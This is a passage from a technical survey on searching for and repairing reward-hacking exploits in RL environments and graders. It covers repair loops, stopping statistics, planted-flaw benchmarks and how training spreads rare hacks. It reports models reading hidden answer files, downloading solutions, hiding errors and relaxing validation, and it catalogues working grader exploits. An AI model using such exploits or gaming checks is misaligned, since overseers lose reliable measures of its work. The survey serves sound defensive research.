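| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
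| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

When Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 rounds of repair without putting the grader in a separate container, attacks with known exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time. A team with limited time should therefore separate the grader before starting any rounds of repair.

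Repair rounds matter more against an attacker that can read the grader, but such an attacker still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts and broke 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three tries. On KernelBench, the corresponding success rate per attempt fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. The 0% from June applies only to attackers that could not read the code.

With all three checks, the honest pass rate fell by only about two percentage points. It fell to 71.2% with no checks, and was 87.6% after removing only replay and 91.5% after removing only the fresh solver, so replay seems to matter most on average. But the experiment included only tasks that Luna could solve, so these figures provide little evidence about over-restriction on harder tasks. On SETA's automatically generated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% even with all three checks.

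### Many small repairs or one large one

An alternative that uses fewer resources is to collect many exploits first and fix them all at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this from the same starting point, with the grader already in a separate container. The hacker made up to 45 attempts per task and stored up to 15 successful exploits. The fixer then made one repair based on all of them.

| Repair | Honest solutions accepted | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the grader's code |
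|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with the three checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without the checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| 15 rounds, with the checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The repeated repairs stopped more attacks, and the Astropy task suggests why. The single repair added new tests, but they relied on a comparison function that the agent's code could replace, from the Python library NumPy. None of the stored exploits attacked that function, because the hacker had collected them before those tests existed. In the repeated version, the hacker attacked the function as soon as the fixer began to use it, and the fixer then removed it. Claude Opus 5, reading the grader, later beat the single repair in all three attempts and the repeated version in none.

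The comparison is not quite fair, because the full loop cost about $1.45 per task in model calls and the single repair $0.24. Zeng and colleagues warn that the extra computation may explain part of the gap. I doubt that it explains most of it, because the loop was already ahead of the version with the same checks after two rounds, when it had made at most six attacks per task, against up to 45 for the single repair. At that point, attackers with the grader's code had a success rate of 76.8% against the loop and 83.3% against the other version. The loop may still have had more chances to revise its patches, which the attack counts don't measure.

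### Searching each new build of a game

Developers also change games for reasons other than repairing flaws. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2020) report in *Regression Testing of Massively Multiplayer Online Role-Playing Games* that NetEase produced three internal versions a day of each of three large games, with 100 to more than 400 sets of changes a day. Any of these changes can create a new flaw or bring back an old one.

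Bergdahl and colleagues argued that learning agents suit this work because a team can retrain them with little or no change to the set-up, while a script often needs rewriting. Experience in production was less encouraging. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing in AAA Games* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained to fly helicopters in *Battlefield 2042* and to move without gravity in *Dead Space*. Gillberg and colleagues write that training directly on a game in active development is virtually impossible, and they recommend starting from a stable copy and accepting updates only once training works. Even then, a later change to the game will almost certainly require retraining, and any change can make recorded human demonstrations useless.

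Random actions from saved states avoid this difficulty because they require no retraining. Lu and colleagues' search of a small map took about 30 minutes, so a studio could run it on every build. Their ten-hour search of a city would take longer than the average gap between NetEase's builds, and would suit a nightly or weekly test better. The team should rebuild the archive each time, since a position saved in an earlier build may now be inside a wall.

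Wu and colleagues instead directed the search towards what had changed between two versions of a game. Their agent plays the new version, and the software then replays the same actions in the old one until the two differ. The agent earns reward for completing the task, for reaching rarely visited states (1/n after n visits), and for moves that lead up to a difference. They tested this on one task with seven known bugs. Random play visited the most states but was poor at finding states that only the new version had. Agents with a curiosity reward found more of those states and more of the bugs. The test was small, and the software could detect only crashes and situations where the player was stuck.

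A search based on position would probably miss most of the bugs that updates cause. *Three Sources of Game Software*, a web page, describes a study of 2,763 bugs in one commercial game. It attributes 93% of regression bugs (those introduced by a change) to the files that define quests and rules, and only 2.5% to source code. Automated tools had found just 19 of the 2,763 bugs. In one example, a player who receives seeds and gives them away can still plant them, because the game doesn't check again that the player has any. Like the key-copying glitch, this bug doesn't take the player to a new position.

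The search should also run at the same game speed as training. When Gillberg and colleagues ran their game faster than normal to shorten training, parked helicopters fell through the ground, a flaw that a search at normal speed would not have found.

### Keeping old exploits as tests

After confirming and shortening an exploit, a team can save it as a regression test, which checks after every change that the old fault has not come back. For a grader, the team stores the cheating submission and checks that the grader still rejects it. In the KernelBench experiment, the grader from round 2 accepted 2% of Gemini's attacks without hints, and the grader from round 5 accepted 61%, with the same correction for over-restriction applied to both. Testing each new grader on a stored set of such attacks would have revealed this setback at once.

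The obvious way to test a repair in a game is to replay the recorded actions. *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (2021) points out that replay doesn't serve its purpose if the game gives a different result each time. The test can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a recording moves a character through a hole in a wall, and a later build makes characters 5% faster. The character now reaches the wall in a different place and stops, so the test passes although the hole is still there.

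Testing the property that the exploit violated is safer. For the hole, the test could load that part of the map, push a character against the wall from many positions and check that the character never gets through. The game industry already uses tests of this kind. According to the survey, the game studio Rare has more than 23,000 automated tests, about 5% of which load part of a game and check a small action.

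A large collection of tests takes a long time to run. *GameRTS* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the work by drawing a graph of the game's states and rerunning only the tests that pass through a changed state. In the paper's example, two tests pass through state 4 and a third passes through state 5, so a change to state 4 would require rerunning only the first two. A change to the physics engine or to shared grading code can reopen an exploit anywhere, so the team should run every test after such a change.

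Each repair also needs a test to confirm that honest play still works. An invisible wall that closes a gap may also block a nearby staircase. The team can replay the intended route, as Zeng and colleagues replay honest solutions. It can also check whether the repair has sealed off any location on Lu and colleagues' list of places that players should be able to reach.

### Changing the physics, the reward or the task

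When the flaw is in the environment, it is usually best to repair the environment. For example, adding the missing collision mesh to Bergdahl and colleagues' hollow wall stops every agent from walking through it, whatever the agent's task or reward. If a team instead penalised agents for walking through the wall, the penalty would have to outweigh the time saved in every task on that level, and an agent with a different reward could still use the shortcut.

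When the environment works as intended, it is better to repair the reward. In CoastRunners, the targets are supposed to reappear for human players. In the simplified version of the boat race, rewarding each target only once would limit the boat to 3 points in the lagoon, compared with 12 for finishing the course. Unlike a penalty for entering the lagoon, this change would also stop similar loops that the search had not found.

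The choice affects how much searching the team has to repeat. If the team changes the reward, it can just rerun the planner on the recorded moves, as long as the records show which targets the boat has already hit. If it changes the physics, the moves near the repair may no longer be possible, so agents have to explore that area again.

Sometimes the flaw is in the task itself. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must shred a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, a shredded file and a deleted one look the same, so a grader running there can't check whether the agent overwrote the file. The team has to either grade the task on a system that can observe the disk or drop the task.

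In another task, the agent was supposed to identify suspicious web addresses by capturing network traffic, but it read them in the program's source code instead. If the team cares about the method, it can hide the source code or choose the addresses at random when the program runs. If the team only wants the addresses, it can rewrite the assignment to allow either method. Neither version of the loop lets the fixer change the assignment, so a person has to make that decision.

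## Deciding when the search has gone far enough

A team that has repaired every exploit it found still has to decide whether to search again, because no number of failed searches can prove that no exploits remain. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) quotes Edsger Dijkstra making the same point about software bugs in 1970.

Much of the research on when to stop concerns fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on millions of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience. Coverage curves, planted flaws and simple statistics give a team more evidence for this decision.

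### What a flat coverage curve shows

A coverage curve plots state coverage against time. It usually rises quickly, then flattens once the agent doing the search has almost stopped reaching states that count as new.

Coverage may stop growing because the searcher lacks the skill to go further. The random agents on Gordillo and colleagues' map never found one crucial bridge, so a tester who ran only those agents could have mistaken a flat coverage curve for a sign that the map was fully explored. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.

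The state description can also flatten the curve. If it records only position, the curve stops rising once agents have reached every position, even if none of them has opened a chest. A tester can check for this by adding a variable, such as the inventory, and recalculating the curve from the logs. If the new curve is still rising, the plateau came from the description.

*SysFuSS* (2026) describes a fuzzer for the software built into devices. The system averages the number of new code branches found over a recent window of iterations and reports a plateau when the average falls below a threshold. A short window reacts quickly but is sensitive to noise. At a plateau, the system switches to symbolic execution rather than stopping. Symbolic execution works out what input would lead down an unexplored branch. Similarly, a game tester could switch from random actions to a trained agent at a plateau.

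*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. This rule is a reasonable way to limit spending, but it doesn't show how much remains unexplored.

The time since the last discovery is an even worse guide. Böhme ran American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer, for a week on the image library libjpeg-turbo. At the 12-hour mark, AFL had last found a new path through the code 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had last found one only 31 seconds earlier, although Böhme estimated that new paths had become about nine times rarer.

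A slowing curve can also jump. In the same experiment, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. Extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL adapting its search to earlier results. In a game, the first agent to get through a locked door could cause a similar jump. Some curves don't flatten within a practical time. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) cites an experiment in which a week of fuzzing produced no plateau.

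### Planted flaws

A more direct test is to plant flaws and measure the search's recall, which is the share of them it finds. If a team plants 20 flaws and the search finds 18, recall is 90%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

The team should calculate recall separately for each kind of flaw. A search that finds all ten missing floors and none of ten item-copying glitches has an overall recall of 50%, but its recall is 100% for the first kind and 0% for the second. The team should also check the logs for flaws that an agent triggered but the oracle didn't flag, because more searching won't fix the oracle.

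Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, and will probably choose a place that agents can reach and an effect that the oracle can detect. In the study with 45 planted bugs, the researchers who planted them also wrote the rules for detecting them. Natural flaws are ones that the developers' own tests missed. Putting previously fixed bugs back into a game makes the test more realistic, but it still covers only bugs that somebody managed to find.

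### Hack-verifiable environments

Another advantage of planted flaws is that software can record their use without a model judging what happened. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in 21 text games, giving the agent a simulated file system alongside each game and planting four kinds of flaws. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, the planted bug accepted guesses that were too short and filled the missing places with letters from the secret word.

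They tested 12 language models, with five trajectories for each model on each game. A trajectory was three plays of the same game in a row, and the agent remembered the earlier plays. The hack rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent used a planted flaw at least once.

| Planted flaw | What counted as a hack | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the answer | Reading the file | 12.7% |
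| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting the bug | 34.8% |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | Reading the file | 17.5% |
| File whose text the game shows to the opponent | Writing to the file | 3.8% |

Nobody told these agents to cheat, so a low hack rate may mean that an agent missed the flaw or chose not to use it. To measure recall, a team would have to run the same environments with agents told to look for exploits.

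A separate Wordle experiment shows how much the difficulty of a planted flaw matters. Roth and colleagues hid the answer file at six levels of difficulty, from giving its location in the instructions to encrypting it inside a crowded set of folders. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file at the easiest level and never at any other, even when listing the files in their home folder would have revealed it. A team that plants a single file could therefore get a rate of 100% or 0%, depending on how hard the file is to find.

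*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 practical tasks. A script put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" inside the agent's container, and monitoring software recorded every access to those files. Five models attempted each task under five sets of instructions. The agent opened the planted files in 359 of the 2,183 completed runs (16.4%). The table shows three of the five sets.

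| Model | No warning | General warning against using vulnerabilities | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. The paper describes a note in the folder as a sign that agents should not explore the folder, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. This ambiguity matters less for recall, which depends on whether the agent found the files.

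The monitoring detects only the planted flaws, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* treats its rates as lower bounds. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes exploits that such monitoring could miss. In an audit of one of these models on the original version of the same 89 tasks, a language-model judge flagged 24 of 500 passing attempts as hacks, spread over ten tasks. In eight of them the agent had read the expected answer in the task's set-up scripts. In four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution from a public website, in one case after deleting its own input. A search agent without internet access could open every planted folder and still not discover that the solution can be downloaded.

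Success with one kind of flaw may not carry over to another. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the assignment, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Of four models tested on both ImpossibleBench and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GLM-5.2 hacked least often on the first and most often on the second. A team that plants only answer files therefore learns little about whether a searcher can find weak tests.

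### Estimating the chance of a new exploit

Exploits that the search has already found also help to estimate how many remain. Suppose 200 independent runs find 12 distinct exploits, and five of these each appear in only one run. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new exploit is

f₁/n = 5/200 = 2.5%

where f₁ is the number of exploits found exactly once and n is the number of runs. The reasoning is that any of the 200 runs could have come last. If each of the five exploits came from a different run, five of the 200 runs found something that no other run did, so about 2.5% of possible last runs would have produced a new exploit.

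Böhme brought this estimate to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and taken 447 paths exactly once. Dividing the inputs by those paths gives an estimate of one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to one for every 1.3 million.

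The method also works if the search has found no exploit. AFL found no crashes in a week. Böhme counted any crash as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash. A game tester could apply this to states if an exploit always produces a new state. If states are described by position, the limit would not cover the key-copying glitch.

A single run can find many new things at once, which distorts the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the 100th run enters a rarely visited part of a program. The number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The usual formula divides that number by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper's version instead counts the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the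 estimate is 3%. On real programs, the median error of this version was one-fifth that of the usual formula. In the example with 12 exploits, if the five that appeared once came from only two runs, the estimate would fall from 2.5% to 1%.

A related formula estimates how many exploits the search has missed:

f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₂ is the number found exactly twice. If f₂ is 3 in the example, f₀ is about 4. The expected number of new exploits in m more runs is

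f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

Another 200 runs should therefore find about three more exploits, after which the chance of finding a new one in the next run would be about 0.75%. The team can compare that benefit with the cost of the runs. Böhme notes that statisticians normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, so this calculation should not be extended much past 400 runs.

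Estimates of the total can be well off. After 12 hours of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL was estimated to find about 6,370 paths eventually. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, of which AFL had found 5,392. But *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, estimates of reachable coverage were usually too low. One proposed remedy is to trust the estimate only once the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Attanayake and colleagues designed experiments to test this rule, so it's too early to rely on it.

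Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a way to check estimates of maximum coverage. They group the same fuzzing data into blocks of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes, and compare the resulting estimates. A reliable estimate shouldn't depend much on the grouping. A tester could do the same with batches of runs.

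The formulas assume that every run has the same chance of finding each exploit. This is false for a curious agent that is still learning, or a hack agent that reads its earlier failures. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that when a fuzzer learns from feedback, its chance of finding a given error rises during the search. The average of past runs can then understate the chance for the next one. To avoid this, a team can restart the learning each time and count each complete search as one run. Gordillo and colleagues' study had five runs by that count, even though each used 320 agents.

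### When every attempt fails

Suppose a hack agent attacks one task n times and always fails. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

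For 30 or more attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. *MC^2* (2022) calls it the Rule-of-3 and cites earlier uses in fuzzing.

Zhong and colleagues stopped repairing a task after three failed attempts to exploit it, which is weak evidence that the task was safe. An exploit rate of even 3% would produce about 30 rewarded exploits in 1,000 training attempts.

Attempts should count only if they test the grader. Bercovich and colleagues averaged about 22 attempts per task, and 22 failed attacks give an upper bound of 13% on the attack success rate. But if the agent solved the task honestly in nine of those attempts, only 13 attacks failed, and the bound rises to 21%. Attempts that share a memory shouldn't be counted as independent. In Roth and colleagues' Wordle experiment, an agent that had used the hidden answer once almost always used it in later games.

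Pooling results from different tasks bounds only the average success rate across them. If 100 tasks each withstand three attacks, the 300 failed attacks limit that average to about 1%, but an individual task could still be easy to hack.

These figures apply only to the same searcher in an unchanged environment. A repair changes the environment, so the team has to start counting again. Böhme adds that such guarantees cover only flaws that the oracle recognises and the searcher can trigger. For example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery won't find a phone app bug that appears only when the battery is low. The figures also don't cover a stronger attacker, which in Rajan's audit hacked more than twice as many tasks.

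### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can't interpret "no exploits found", or even "58% hackable", without knowing how the search worked. The table lists the details to ask for and fills them in for Rajan's audit of 49 software-repair tasks. The entries describe the version of the audit in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 could see part of the reference solution.

| Detail | What to ask | Rajan's audit |
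|---|---|---|
| Searcher and version | Which model or algorithm searched? | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Access | What could it read and change? | It read the bug report, the tests and 30 lines of the reference, and wrote patches |
| Budget | How many attempts did each task get? | Up to three patches per run |
| Repeated runs | How many runs were there, and how much did they agree? | Three runs, with 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each and 35 overall |
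| State description | What counts as a new state or a separate exploit? | Each hackable task counts once, however many exploits it has |
| Oracle | What decides that an event is an exploit? | A different result from the reference on at least one of 6 to 12 inputs |
| Planted-flaw recall | How many known flaws of each kind did the search find? | Apparently not measured |
| Unresolved cases | Where did the search fail or give no clear answer? | 14 tasks with no confirmed exploit |

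The three runs give an estimate of how many more hackable tasks a fourth would find. Of the 35 tasks hackable in at least one run, 29 were hackable in at least two, leaving six that were hackable in only one. The Good–Turing formula divides those six by the three runs, which predicts two new hackable tasks in the fourth. The average rate of 57.8% implies that eight tasks were hackable in exactly two runs, which puts the estimated total of hackable tasks at about 37. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but repeating the same attack many more times would probably find few new hackable tasks.

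On four of the 14 remaining tasks, the attacker wrote patches that passed the tests but did not count as exploits. On the other ten, no patch passed. Those ten may have strong tests, or they may be too hard for Claude Sonnet 5.5. To find out, a reviewer could ask the team to deliberately weaken the tests on those ten tasks and run the attacker again. If it still can't pass, its failure on the original tests is weak evidence that they are strong.

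## Whether a search before training finds what a trained agent will exploit

When a search stops finding exploits, other exploits may remain that the searcher could not find in the time available. The agent in training will make far more attempts on the same tasks and improve as it goes. How much a search catches in advance depends on how far the searcher's advantages make up for the agent's additional attempts and improvement.

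### The case for searching first

Most flaws exist before training starts. A wall without a collision mesh is passable before any agent learns to walk through it, and a test that accepts an empty list does so from the first step. Training changes how likely an agent is to use such a flaw, so a searcher can find it without predicting how the agent will develop. But a search before training can miss flaws that arise later, when a learned reward model changes or a team adds new tasks halfway through. It can also miss faults that appear only when thousands of copies of an environment run at once.

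Searching also costs much less than a spoiled run. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi puts the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model at $2.6 million. Zeng and colleagues' repair loop cost about $1.45 per task in model calls, so attacking and repairing 10,000 tasks would cost about $14,500, less than 1% of Xiaomi's bill. This comparison leaves out the time people spend checking the results, but also any lasting damage to the model, which fixing the tasks afterwards would not undo. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which exploits learned in coding environments led to broader misbehaviour, including sabotage.

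A searcher weaker than the trained agent can also find the exploits that agent would use. The searcher can read the grader's code, start from a list of known exploits, return to any saved state and concentrate on cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model attacked and repaired graders, which then resisted attacks by a stronger model that couldn't read their code. In a small environment, a planner can use recorded moves to work out the best policy for any reward, even if the agents that made those moves were too unskilled to follow that policy.

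### Exploits that need a trained agent

Some exploits become possible only after an agent has learned several other skills. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known case in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the barricades, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place.

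The seekers discovered "box surfing" only after well over 100 million episodes. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it.

An untrained agent had almost no chance of doing this. But a tester who suspected the fault could have placed an agent on a box on the first day, made it push, and seen the box move. A search with restarts might also have found it once its archive contained a state with an agent on a box. The episode is therefore good evidence that exploits can appear late in training, but weaker evidence that nobody could have found this one earlier.

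Behaviour can also change abruptly as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying ability on rewards that differed slightly from the intended goal. In a simulation of cars joining a motorway, the goal was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller neural networks let the cars merge, but networks above a certain size learned to hold a car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast while the cars behind it waited. A tester who tried only the smaller networks would have missed this flaw in the reward.

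Even without new skills, an agent in training gets many more chances to find an exploit than a searcher does. Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per training step, or about 25,000 in total. At that rate, an exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up two or three times per step.

### How training makes a rare exploit common

A single success can have a large effect on later behaviour. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the results:

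advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose only one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1, and it does so through an exploit. Its advantage is 3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. If half the attempts had earned the reward, each successful one would have had an advantage of only 1. Training therefore reinforces a rare exploit especially strongly on a task that the model can't solve honestly.

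Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests how rare a behaviour can be at first and still become dominant during training. The company asked a small language model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, with a different word in each training run.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
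|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Even "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100, when the run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe if the model has some chance of producing it. The experiment supports this for single words. But an exploit that takes ten correct actions in a row may start out far rarer than 0.16%, and training can't reinforce it if it never appears in any attempt.

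In a second experiment, the model had to write short texts that met a list of rules, and it got a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The difficulty of the visible task changed how soon the hidden reward took over. Half the texts contained "silver" after 77 steps when the visible score was moderately hard to improve, after 47 when the score was perfect from the start, and after 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule and almost never did. If every text gets the same visible score, only the hidden reward distinguishes them.

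Prime Intellect therefore describes reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. Hacking requires a flaw to exploit, in this case the hidden reward, and the training dynamics affect how soon hacking takes over.

Banning the letter "v", which appears in "silver", led the model to use "silver" more readily, because the ban made the visible task harder. Similarly, a repaired grader that rejects honest solutions could make an agent more likely to use the remaining exploits.

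### Predicting when hacking will take over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows why ranking flaws by how often an untrained model uses them can mislead a team that expects rarer exploits to take longer to spread. The paper reports 325 training runs in which small Qwen language models solved programming problems scored by a flawed grader. In most of the set-ups, the model could write its own version of the test function, and the grader would run it. In the rest, the model could memorise the answers to example tests shown in the prompt.

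The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step when at least half the attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point than one that hacked less. Even with the same starting model, the onset depended on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate. It also varied between runs with identical settings.

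Exploitation tended to start earlier when the agent had more attempts per task. An exploit with a 0.5% chance per attempt has an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 27% chance in 64. Exploitation also started earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploits. This fits Prime Intellect's result for tasks that were too hard.

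The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why their findings about the initial rate seem to conflict. Prime Intellect changed the rewarded word and kept the model and training settings the same, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and settings. The initial rate may therefore help rank exploits within one planned run but be a poor guide to when hacking will start in another. Both studies add to Pan and colleagues' earlier finding about the agent's capability by showing that the same model can begin to hack early or late depending on how a team trains it.

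Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset without running the full training. For each task it keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. After each simulated batch of attempts, it updates them roughly as

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α and β depend on what happened in the batch. A hack on one task can raise the probability of hacking on another, so the simulator can also identify the tasks most likely to spread an exploit. The highest-ranked examples were shortcuts such as a program with stored answers for a few inputs.

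The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset in eight unseen set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Its typical error was 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%. In a separate test, four task orders chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

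A simulator like this is useful after a search has found a flaw the team can't repair, because the team can use it to plan a run that should end before the exploit takes over. It can't reveal an unknown flaw, since it needs earlier runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks. The evidence comes from only two kinds of flaw in one pool of programming problems.

### Xiaomi's repeated screening

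Xiaomi tested screening on a much larger scale. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the company gave a hack agent examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files, and told it to look for new ones too. The agent found many exploits that the researchers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up had missed. Repairing the environments and rerunning the agent repeatedly exposed more weaknesses, so the researchers continued until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

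During the final training runs of both models, the share of attempts that Xiaomi confirmed as hacks stayed below 2%. That is an encouraging result, but the company took several other measures at the same time:

- It first trained the models on examples in which MiMo recognised its own cheating and corrected it.
- It deleted build logs, leftover patches, caches and later versions of the code from the task containers.
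- It cut off network access to published fixes and told the models not to look for existing solutions.
- It audited attempts throughout training and used the findings to repair environments.
- It gave no reward to attempts that a grading model had confirmed as hacks.

The last measure makes the 2% figure especially hard to interpret. If an exploit earns nothing whenever the grading model catches it, training is less likely to make it common, so the hacking rate can stay low while the flaw remains. Xiaomi reports no comparison run without the hack agent.

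The company compared runs of its smaller model with and without the online grading model. Without it, the trained models increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Because the grading model also ranked the quality of successful solutions, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding reward from hacks, but it shows that measures during training affected the kind of behaviour that screening is meant to prevent.

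The figure also counts only confirmed hacks, so it leaves out any that the grading model missed. Even 2% of a training step is about 500 attempts. The better evidence for screening is that the hack agent found exploits that earlier training had not revealed. That result doesn't depend on how the models behaved afterwards.

Xiaomi later released some of its training tasks. Zarov and colleagues used them and found that 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks (19%) had the reference implementation on the main branch of the repository inside the container. Xiaomi's stated procedure was to remove all later versions of the code from every task. *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't state whether the hack agent had screened the released tasks, so the screening may have missed the leak, or Xiaomi may have introduced it when preparing the release.

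### Flaws that appeared during training

Zarov and colleagues' company, General Reasoning, trained a model called Avalon-M1-Mini in 147 environments to work in teams of up to nine agents. The researchers audited environments before the run but still made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during it.

They examined between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions every one to three days. They looked for events that should never happen, such as two final results in one session, and for commands that read the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that one fixed answer was earning part of the reward. They reconstructed the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did.

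Only some of the 305 fixes addressed problems that a search before training would have missed. Many dealt with ordinary failures, such as faults that ended sessions early (49 repositories) and broken or wrongly graded tasks (34 repositories). The team also added many public environments after training had begun, so a search before training could not have covered them.

The appendix on these flaws doesn't give a date for each one, but it reports that many kinds were first found during training, not in code review. This compares training with code review, which is a weaker test than running a hack agent.

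The table lists the flaws in the reward and grading that an agent could exploit. A repository can appear in more than one row. The last column gives a possible way a team could have looked for each kind of flaw before training.

| Flaw | Repositories fixed | Possible check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, error messages or other data revealed the answer | 60 | Submit wrong answers and search the replies for the reference |
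| The agent could recover the solution from files, code history or the network | 14 | Search all of these for the reference solution |
| A program meant to be written from scratch called an existing tool | 15 | Submit a program that only passes its input to that tool |
| A program stored the outputs for public test cases | 2 | Submit a table of stored outputs |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 | Submit constant and empty answers |
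| The reward favoured passive play or unnecessary actions | 11 | Run agents that do nothing or repeat one action |

Most of these checks need no trained agent. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A submission that printed "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. One trial submission before training would have exposed the flaw. Zarov and colleagues now recommend testing every environment with submissions that always pass, always fail or return nothing, to make sure they score close to zero.

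In another environment, the task was to write a database server in Rust. One team of agents submitted a Rust program that started a server written in Python. The grader was supposed to run submissions in an isolated area that prevented this, but the isolation had never worked. A tester could have found this fault, too, by trying to start Python from a submitted program.

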